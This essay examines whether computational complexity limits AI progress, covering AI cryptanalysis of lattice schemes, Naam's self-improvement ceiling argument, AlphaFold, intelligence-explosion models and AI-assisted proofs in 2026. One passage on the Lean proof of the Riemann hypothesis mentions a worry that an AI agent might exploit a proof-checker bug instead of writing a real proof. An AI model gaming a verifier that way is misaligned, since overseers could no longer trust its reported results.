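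A short proof shows that no secret is harder to find than a typical one. Given examples with secret s, a solver can pick a random list t and add a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ to each label. The examples now have the secret s + t, which is completely random, and a solver who finds it can subtract t to recover s. A method that worked on only 1% of secrets would work on any secret after a few hundred tries, each with a new t. The same trick works for parity with noise, if the subset can be of any size.

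Regev also linked learning with errors to worst-case lattice problems, as with the encryption scheme in the previous section, following an approach that Miklós Ajtai pioneered in 1996. An efficient method for solving typical instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum method for finding nearly shortest vectors in every lattice. But that lattice problem allows fairly loose approximations, and theorists have good reasons to think it isn't NP-hard, so learning with errors could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

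Neural networks have made some progress on learning with errors. In *TAPAS*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) report that AI attacks rival or outperform conventional ones for certain settings of the problem. They released datasets because generating the training examples takes a lot of computing time and expertise. The published successes mainly involve secrets with special structure, such as lists of mostly zeros, which shrink the search as a small k does for parity. Attacks that learn the secret from examples have not broken the versions people use to protect data.

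### AI and cryptography in 2026

AI can also attack a cipher by doing mathematics, and this approach has made more progress. A model can find a flaw in a scheme without learning the secret function by gradient descent, so the limits on gradient descent do not protect the scheme. Security depends on assumptions that no efficient method can break the scheme, and nobody has proved any of them. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky.

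In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. A month later, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to show that eight published constructions do not meet their designers' claims. In each case, the flaw was in how the designers had used a hardness assumption, and the assumption itself was not broken.

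Anthropic's results on lattices, published in November, bear more directly on the assumptions. Practical schemes save time and space by using structured lattices, which have more algebraic regularity than generic ones. Anthropic's AI-produced papers give a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured versions of learning with errors in about n^(log n) steps, which grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers.

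The formula leaves out constants, so it doesn't show how many operations an actual attack would take. For n = 256, the value in the current standards, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁶⁴, which would be alarmingly few, but CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use these standards to do nothing for now. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, says it remains confident in them.

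The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to another line of attack on structured lattices, this time using ordinary computers. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026) derives running times that grow more slowly than exponentially, but does not claim a practical attack. The underlying algorithm is the one Szeider found to be exhaustive search on any input a computer could store.

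On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards (designed to resist quantum computers) and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

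The statement doesn't name any algorithm. Three days earlier, US officials had referred to the discoveries and urged a faster move to the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the National Security Agency's guidance tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several older encryption methods but doesn't claim that anyone has broken them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since paused their cryptography research at the US government's request, so outsiders may wait some time for details.

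### Which learning theorems are affected

None of the announcements overturns a known theorem about learning. The statistical-query bound for parity requires no hardness assumption, and the 2024 theorem about human-like behaviour requires only NP ⊄ BPP. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem about small networks relies on the hardness of problems on unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack.

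Some older theorems are more exposed to the undisclosed weaknesses. In the late 1980s, Kearns and Valiant proved that several simple kinds of rule are hard to learn if certain number problems, such as factoring, are hard. The joint statement recommends post-quantum standards because they rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses are most likely in the older public-key systems, most of which depend on factoring or related problems. If the weaknesses led to a polynomial-time method for factoring, the theorems that assume factoring is hard would rest on a false assumption. A weakness that only made today's keys less secure would not affect these theorems, which concern how quickly computing time grows with the size of the problem. The theorems do not cover quantum learners, because Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring in 1994.

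These events mean that a limit based on a cryptographic assumption may fail before the forecast period ends. AI systems are now among the best tools for testing such assumptions, and in 2026 they also refuted two well-known assumptions outside cryptography. The lattice findings suggest that assumptions about structured problems are more likely to fail than those about unstructured ones.

### Abilities that human-level AI may not need

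If the remaining assumptions all hold, no AI system will efficiently learn to predict the output of a good cipher from examples. Few of the other cases give such a firm prediction about a particular ability. But people can't learn to predict ciphers this way either. No professional could look at a million labeled random strings of 100 bits and spot which 20 bits determine the label. Human codebreakers have usually relied on careless operators, stolen keys and badly designed machines, and an AI system could exploit these too.

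The hard functions are also unusual. Goldberg and colleagues note that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient methods than the fully general problem. A disease that depended on the parity of 20 genes would be almost impossible to explain from patient records alone. If some of the genes also raised the risk on their own, researchers could find those first and use them to find the others, as with the early terms of the staircase function.

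Long projects judged only by their final result are perhaps the most similar to parity of the tasks that human-level AI needs to do. If a project succeeds only when 20 decisions are all right, and nothing before the end shows which were wrong, a system that learns by trial and error gets hardly any signal. Most real projects provide feedback earlier. Code fails particular tests, experiments give intermediate readings, and colleagues object to bad plans. Someone arguing for long timelines from the hardness of parity would need to identify an essential human skill that lacks such feedback and explain how people learn it.

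## Protein folding and the 2014 argument against rapid AI progress

In early 2014, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used computational complexity to forecast AI progress. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he agreed that people could build machines with minds but argued that these machines would not rapidly design ever smarter successors, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Protein folding was one of his examples. Six years later, an AI system predicted the structures of most proteins in a blind test almost as accurately as laboratory experiments do.

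Naam's complexity argument is about how fast AI would improve after reaching roughly human level, and it has little bearing on when AI would reach that level. He expected human-level AI to take a long time for other reasons, mainly that nobody knew how to build it and that companies had little incentive to try, although companies now have that incentive.

### A ceiling on self-improvement

To model molecules exactly, chemists have to solve Schrödinger's equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Naam noted that even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. By analogy, he supposed that designing a mind of ability N might take N² units of work. An AI of ability 2 does two units of work, so it can build a successor with N² = 2. The successor's ability is √2, or about 1.41, 70% of its designer's.

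That figure, from the original post, is wrong. By the same formula, a team of ability 1 could only have built an AI of ability 1, but the example begins with a team that built an AI twice as able as itself. ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and other readers discussed the mistake online, and one of them traced it to Naam dividing by √2 instead of multiplying. Naam later corrected the post.

In the corrected version, one period of work at ability 1 is enough to design an AI of ability 2, so it covers a difficulty of 2² = 4. An AI of ability 2 does twice as much in the same period:

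N² = 4 × 2 = 8, so N ≈ 2.83.

The successor is 41% better than the first AI, which designed it. The next one's ability, N, satisfies N² = 4 × 2.83, so it is only 19% better than its predecessor. The gains keep shrinking, and ability never passes 4, which is twice that of the first AI.

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. The same calculation works if difficulty grows as Nᵖ for other values of p:

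| Difficulty grows as | Improvement in the first step | Ceiling, relative to the first AI |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | none |
| N^1.1 | 88% | 1,024 times |
| N^1.5 | 59% | 4 times |
| N² | 41% | 2 times |
| N³ | 26% | 1.4 times |

The result depends heavily on p. Naam took p = 2 from the running time of chemistry programs, but that running time is no evidence of how hard it is to design minds. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations, because both depend on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

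### Changing the assumptions

The ceiling exists because every generation gets the same amount of time and has to start from scratch. At ability 4, an AI can do just enough work in one period to design another AI of ability 4. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that it could copy itself instead. Suppose that each AI builds on its predecessors' work and improves continuously. Reaching ability N takes N²/4 units of work in total, and an AI of ability N does N units per period. Ability then rises by 2 every period without limit, from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and so on, instead of stopping once it has doubled to 4. Naam could still doubt that there would be a sudden takeoff, because this progress is steady.

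The model also assumes that computing power stays fixed. If the first AI has twice the team's resources, it can design a successor with N² = 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, so N = 4. If resources double again, the next successor has N² = 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so N = 8. Ability then doubles every generation, even though difficulty grows as N².

Naam's example of Intel fits this version better. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better chips, which helped design the next ones. Naam observes that the time per doubling stayed roughly constant, and counts this as evidence against a takeoff. It is evidence against a sudden takeoff, but a constant doubling time still means exponential growth, and Intel's chips improved far more than twofold.

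Another assumption is that one number measures both how much research an AI can do and how hard that AI is to design. But a thousand copies of an AI are no harder to design than one. If their work added up, a thousand copies of the first AI could design a successor of ability 89. If they duplicated so much work that they did only as much as 32 copies, the successor's ability would be 16. However, an AI could be better than people at most of the research and still be held up by a step it does badly. Naam also doubts that the first smarter-than-human AI would match the whole team that built it, let alone have twice the team's ability.

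*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts such assumptions into an equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is an AI system's capability, k is a constant and r describes the returns to capability. If r is 0, growth is linear, and if r is 1, it is exponential. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which means that the model must stop being accurate before then. If difficulty grows as Nᵖ and work accumulates, r equals 2 − p, so Naam's N² gives linear growth.

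One popular model has r = 1 + λ − β. λ measures how well the work of extra researchers adds up, with 1 meaning that twice as many get twice as much done, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6, growth is explosive when β is 0.4 (r = 1.2) but slower than exponential when β is 0.8 (r = 0.8). Forecasters have to estimate λ and β from data about research, because complexity classes don't provide them. The model also treats A as efficiency, so it describes AI becoming cheaper to run rather than more intelligent.

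*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also shows that A cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time needed to produce each generation shrinks towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least a month, progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not follow the r > 1 curve for long.

### Folding on a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Chains tend to settle into low-energy shapes, so one way to predict a protein's shape is to search for the one with the lowest energy.

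Theorists have mostly studied this search in a simplified model that Ken Dill proposed in 1985. Each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. The chain lies on a grid, one amino acid to a point. Two H's are in contact if they are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain, and the aim is to fold the chain so that it has as many contacts as possible. The chain HPPH has no contacts when it is straight and one when it bends into a square. For a chain of 100 amino acids on a flat grid, each link after the first can go in at most three directions, so there are up to 3⁹⁸, or about 6 × 10⁴⁶, arrangements.

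Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that this problem is NP-complete on a flat grid. That same year, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a three-dimensional grid, using a reduction from bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into a set of boxes. They encoded the sizes in a chain whose H's can form a perfect cube only if the items fit.

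Some researchers treated such proofs as evidence about what computers would be able to do. *Protein Folding in the 2D Hydrophobic-Hydrophilic (HP) Square Lattice Model is Chaotic* (2016) cited NP-completeness as a reason to doubt that anyone would ever find a fully accurate prediction model.

Other researchers were more careful. An early hardness paper, *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, limited its conclusion to algorithms and left open how the result relates to the behaviour of real molecules. Istrail and Lam (2009), in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Protein Folding in Lattice Models*, noted that the grid model simplifies proteins but also generalises them, because it treats every string of H's and P's as a protein. A more realistic model can be easier to solve because its extra constraints rule out many shapes. Istrail and Lam also rejected the argument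 that nature must solve NP-hard problems quickly because real proteins fold quickly.

Approximation helps in the grid model but does not explain the later success with real proteins. In *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal*, Hart presented a fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the best possible score, but a fold with three-eighths of the possible contacts may look nothing like the right one.

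### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

CASP is a blind test of structure prediction held every two years. The organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out but not yet released. In the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind entered a neural network called AlphaFold 2.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 87 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units. AlphaFold's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the entries, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

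AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the competition. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match among the structures used in training, its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

The network's running time grows faster than Naam's N². After the contest, Jumper and colleagues found that predicting a chain of 384 amino acids took 1.1 minutes on one graphics processor, and a chain of 2,500 took 2.1 hours. The second chain is 6.5 times as long and took about 115 times as much time, so the time grew roughly as the 2.5th power of the length. Two hours is still a short wait for a structure that might take months or years to find in a laboratory.

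### Why natural proteins were easier

Natural proteins differ from arbitrary chains because organisms need them to fold reliably. A chain that gets stuck in the wrong shape usually can't function, and misfolded proteins can clump together and cause disease. Natural selection therefore tends to remove chains that fold badly, but it hasn't acted on the chains that encode bin-packing puzzles.

Evolution also left data that make the search easier. Two amino acids may be far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation changes one, a matching change in the other may preserve the shape, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. By comparing many related sequences, a program can infer which amino acids touch and so rule out most possible shapes. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned to this evidence around 2010, as it became clear that calculations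 from physics alone would not be accurate enough.

AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on comparisons between related protein sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond about 100.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested what the related sequences contribute. For 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes, they ranked the candidates by AlphaFold's confidence scores without giving AlphaFold any related sequences. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.760 for a standard hand-designed energy function. But when AlphaFold had neither candidates nor related sequences, its predictions scored only 0.408 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

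They concluded that AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function and was using the related sequences to find the right region to search. Recognising a good shape was easier than finding one, as with the problems in NP. AlphaFold 2 succeeded without making the general search easy, because it had information that the hardness proofs leave out and only had to work on proteins that exist. Structure prediction did not require exact physical simulation, which Naam was right to call intractable.

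Some related problems remain harder in 2026, and the general grid problem is still NP-complete. A protein that moves between several shapes has no single structure to predict. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes a highly mobile protein from CASP14 for which AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the experimental data less well than the laboratory's structure. Proteins with few known relatives give the network less evidence, and a correct final shape does not show how the chain reached it. AlphaFold 2 was also weak on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contacts with different chains, though DeepMind extended it to such complexes with AlphaFold-Multimer in 2021 and improved on this with AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

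### Gwern's reply

*Complexity no Bar to AI* is by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who reconstructed the wider argument that complexity will keep AI from having large effects. It has several premises, and Gwern disputes each of them:

- **Most important tasks are in hard complexity classes, so AI can solve only small cases.** Gwern replies that the proofs concern exact answers to the worst cases of general problems. People can also change the task. For example, a warehouse can paint lines on its floor so that its robots always know where they are.
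- **The best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.** Complexity classes ignore constant factors and total resources, and an AI might have far better hardware or far more of it.
- **Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards.** In competition, a small advantage can decide who wins. Delivery companies have thin profit margins, so cutting another 1–2% from the cost of their routes could put them well ahead of rivals.
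- **Small advantages stay small.** Gwern uses chess ratings to estimate that a leading program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, its chance of winning would be about 99.8%.
- **There will be few AI agents.** A Go champion takes more than 15 years to train, whereas anyone with a trained Go program can copy it to another computer.

The reply about resources is the weakest. If the time needed grows as 2ⁿ, even a thousandfold increase in computing power barely raises the size of problem an AI can handle. The premise is therefore roughly true for tasks that remain exponential in practice, and Gwern needs the other replies to show that such tasks don't limit what AI can achieve.

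Gwern's essay shows that the general argument does not prove AI will have small effects, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would be fast. Gwern acknowledges that establishing a limit on AI would take a much more detailed analysis, linking computing resources to performance and performance to real-world outcomes. A forecast of rapid progress needs the same analysis.

### Tasks that are hard in practice

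In an online discussion of the essay, lazygraduatestudent and gwern debated how much complexity theory can predict. Lazygraduatestudent, who studies the theory, agreed that worst cases and constant factors matter, but objected that many problems are hard in practice and that theory also gives reasons to expect this. The main example was predicting chaotic systems, and others were scheduling flights, proving theorems, finding bugs and folding proteins.

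Gwern answered that an AI could sometimes control what it cannot predict. People can't forecast the weather far ahead, for instance, but they can plan around the forecasts they have. An attacker who can't break a cipher may be able to break into the computer that holds the message. The theorist replied that needing access to the computer is a real limit, and that people could defend against it.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way from NP-hardness, because the obstacle is missing information about the starting conditions, which faster computers can't supply. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The same limit applies to people, so it restricts what AI could ever do but doesn't make human-level AI harder to build.

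Protein folding turned out to be a poor example for the 2014 argument. The theorist expected computers to beat people at such tasks but to remain "extremely far from optimal", yet AlphaFold 2's predictions are close to the experimental structures for many natural proteins.

The theorist's stronger point was that if designing intelligent systems is hard enough, human-level AI might also be bad at it, and could take a century to double its own ability. Gwern's replies don't rule this out. We could find out by measuring how much AI helps AI researchers.

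### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

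The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind and co-wrote the AlphaFold paper, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in a Financial Times interview. Al Bayan carried the interview in Arabic as Morris's *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. AI might be doing a growing share of the work while new ideas become harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed between the October measurements and the newest models. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with an earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu's view of what caused recent gains can't show how quickly the lab would have progressed without AI.

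AI could write most of the code without speeding up research very much. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project is only about 1.4 times faster. Researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for training runs, which also limit how short each generation can be.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR in November and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. These improvements could soon shorten the research steps that still depend on people, but test scores alone aren't enough to tell how much faster a lab works.

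The steady trend in the October report is compatible with Naam's belief in diminishing returns. When difficulty grows as N² and computing power doubles with each generation, his model predicts steady exponential growth, even though each AI helps design the next. To tell this apart from the start of an explosion, forecasters would need to know how much progress a lab makes with and without AI's help, using the same amount of computing power.

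## Proof search and the hardness assumptions refuted with AI in 2026

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up a lab's research. Mathematics gives a cleaner test of what AI can do, because a computer can check a finished proof. In 2026 AI systems helped settle two of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Two philosophers had concluded in 2024 that the great open questions would remain hard for AI. They based this on results like the one logicians proved in the 1930s, that no program can settle every mathematical question.

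### Why proofs are hard to find

A formal proof starts from axioms and follows fixed rules, so a program can check each step. Finding a proof is much harder. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a given set of axioms proves it. A program that could do this could also decide which programs eventually stop, which Turing had proved impossible. This is because writing out a program's run step by step proves that it stops if it does, and sound axioms will not prove that a program stops if it runs forever.

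This matters less than one might expect when a proof exists, because a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach it. But the search can take too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols.

A more practical problem is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, with the input padded to at least n symbols. This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because checking a proof is quick. It is NP-hard because any logical formula can be turned into the statement that some choice of true and false values satisfies it. If the formula is satisfiable, a short proof lists the values and works through the clauses. If it isn't, the statement is false and has no proof. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too. Kurt Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter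 to John von Neumann, fifteen years before Cook's theorem. He remarked that a machine needing only about n or n² steps could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

Even some very simple parts of mathematics are intractable. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and a program can decide every statement in it. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such program needs at least

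2^(2^(cn)) steps

on some statements of length n, for some constant c > 0. If c were 0.1, some statements of 100 symbols would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. This bound does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

### The argument from inherent difficulty

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, used these results to argue that AI will not make significant open questions easy to settle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

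1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The complexity of deciding provability in general is a reasonable measure of how difficult this is.
3. For axioms strong enough to support real mathematics, that complexity is very high.
4. Problems of high complexity are hard to solve in general on any computer people can build.
5. So settling significant open questions will remain inherently difficult, whatever happens in AI.

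Protein folding and translation once looked intractable too. Dean and Naibo respond to this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* by arguing that provability is complete for its complexity class. A method that settled every case of provability would also solve every other problem in the class, including problems that provably no method can solve. This is presumably not true of translation or of folding the proteins found in nature.

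Dean and Naibo also looked at what automated methods had achieved. In 2016, for example, Marijn Heule and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. The proof is an enormous but finite search. Dean and Naibo observed that most successes came from brute force of this kind, and that it suited the statements, which had the form "there is a number n with property φ", where φ is easy to check. If such an n exists, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will find it.

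Most famous open questions do not have this form. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

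and σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program can check any particular n, but there are always more to check. Trying numbers could therefore refute the hypothesis but never prove it.

Dean and Naibo accepted that a search through proofs could in principle succeed, because the statement "there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" has the easy form. They also accepted that the argument might come to seem obsolete if automation settled enough of the questions mathematicians care about. But they thought that until headlines announced an automated proof that settled a significant question, mathematicians had reason to expect such questions to stay hard for machines.

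### What AI proved in 2026

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported in September 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem by proving that the equations describing moving fluids can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found by working with Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported in August that a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it.

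Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Mathematicians had already begun to use Lean to claim a theorem before explaining it properly, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September.

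Lean's users certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they checked:

- Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Only the first of these required close reading by mathematicians, and the statement of the hypothesis is short. Finding the proof had taken months, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

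A proof checker can have bugs, and AI models had become good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing a real proof, although he had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Breitner wrote a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis without extensive guidance. Alpöge chose the strategy, which adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts that Alpöge had not yet mastered.

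*How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes more fully how people and AI shared the work, though on a smaller result. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a system of linear equations by starting with a guess and repeatedly moving to the nearest point that satisfies one of the equations. His method is the oldest published form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which engineers use to train neural networks. Dereziński and Dong wanted to know how many steps it needs to reach an error of ε if it picks equations at random. They had reduced the question to an inequality, and ChatGPT had proved a version of it that gave about 1/ε^(4/3) steps. For ε = 0.0001, that is about 215,000 steps, ignoring constants. The inequality could not give a much better answer, so the obstacle was now the reduction, which was the human part of the argument.

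They next gave the whole question to two models. After 93 minutes, ChatGPT returned only an assessment that the problem appeared to be open. Gemini produced an attempted proof, but it had gaps and relied on a theorem that was not in the paper it cited. The attempt also connected the question to a branch of mathematics that the researchers did not know. When they passed this idea to ChatGPT, it produced an elementary proof that about 1/ε steps are enough, or 10,000 in the example. Dereziński and Dong checked the proof themselves.

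### Why the hardness results still stand

These successes do not contradict any of the hardness theorems. The theorems cover every statement anyone could write down, including statements that encode arbitrary programs or satisfiability puzzles. Mathematicians pick open questions connected to things they already understand, and a proof can use those connections. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was Stepanov's argument about an easier related problem. For fluids, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had simulated a possible breakdown of some closely related equations in 2013, according to Quanta Magazine. A statement of Presburger arithmetic built to encode a long computation has no such connections.

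The argument from inherent difficulty therefore fails at its second step. The complexity of provability in general is a poor measure of how hard mathematicians' questions are to answer, just as the complexity of folding arbitrary chains was a poor guide to the difficulty of folding natural proteins.

The Riemann proof was not another case of brute force in Dean and Naibo's sense. They used that term for searches that were not guided by the mathematical content of the question and that produced proofs too long for anyone to survey. The Riemann proof is certainly too long to survey at the moment, since a version in ordinary mathematical language runs to about 250,000 pages, but ideas from number theory guided the search from the beginning.

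The argument would have little bearing on human-level AI even if it were sound, because it applies equally to people. Dean and Naibo themselves say that proof is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for humans. A logician who commented on their summary accepted that complexity limits what AI can do, but saw no reason it should stop AI from finding proofs much faster than mathematicians do.

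They are still right that no method will settle every question, because the theorems guarantee that any given method will fail on some statements, although they don't show which ones. A list of successes also doesn't show how often AI fails. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes Computational Complexity, pointed out in June that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. That is a remarkable number, but we can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems the company tried.

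### Fixed computation per token

In 2025 Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued that some tasks are too complex for language models, and for AI agents built on them, to carry out or even check. A transformer does a limited amount of computing for each token it produces. For a text of N tokens, the amount grows roughly as N². They concluded that the model cannot do a task that needs more steps than this.

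The limit applies to a single token. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens does roughly 10,000 times as much computing as it does for one, and it can use the earlier tokens as notes. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that transformers are computationally universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given enough steps and precision.

Long reasoning can still be too slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. At one token per multiplication and 100 tokens a second, a model would need almost four months to write them out. An agent with access to a computer can instead write a few lines of code and have the answer in about a second. It can also leave checking to a program, as Alpöge did with Lean.

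Neither long reasoning nor tools make exponential running times manageable. For tasks that really do take exponential time, Sikka and Sikka's conclusion is correct, but it applies to every computer and to people, so it does not identify a task that people can do and AI agents can't.

### Token use and worst-case complexity

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models write more when a problem has a higher worst-case complexity, as one might expect if each token is a step of computation. They gave five open-weight models, working in text without tools, twelve standard problems on lists of 10 to 100 numbers, with 32 instances at each size. They then ranked the problems by worst-case running time and by the average length of each model's answers. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.008 to 0.213, where 1 would mean the orders were the same and 0 that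 they were unrelated.

In one comparison, a model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting 80 numbers than at subset sum, the NP-hard problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. Sorting takes only about n log n steps, but the model has to write out the whole list, and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

Subset sum can also be easy on ordinary lists. A list of 80 whole numbers below 1,000 has 2⁸⁰ subsets but fewer than 80,000 possible totals, so each total has more than 10¹⁹ solutions on average. The instances that make the problem NP-hard use much larger numbers and have few solutions or none.

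When Wu and colleagues ranked tasks by how accuracy improved with more tokens, the average correlation between models was 0.83. So some tasks are consistently harder for language models, but worst-case complexity is a poor predictor of which ones. The study used short, generated lists, and instances designed to be hard might give a different result.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

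AI proofs have also overturned some of theorists' beliefs about which problems are hard. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, searches inwards from both ends of the list for two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps in total. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points.

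Both problems are tractable, but after decades without a substantial improvement, theorists conjectured that no method could lower either exponent. They then used reductions to show that many other problems would be just as hard to speed up. This line of research is called fine-grained complexity.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) conjectures. Its algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP when the numbers are integers of moderate size.

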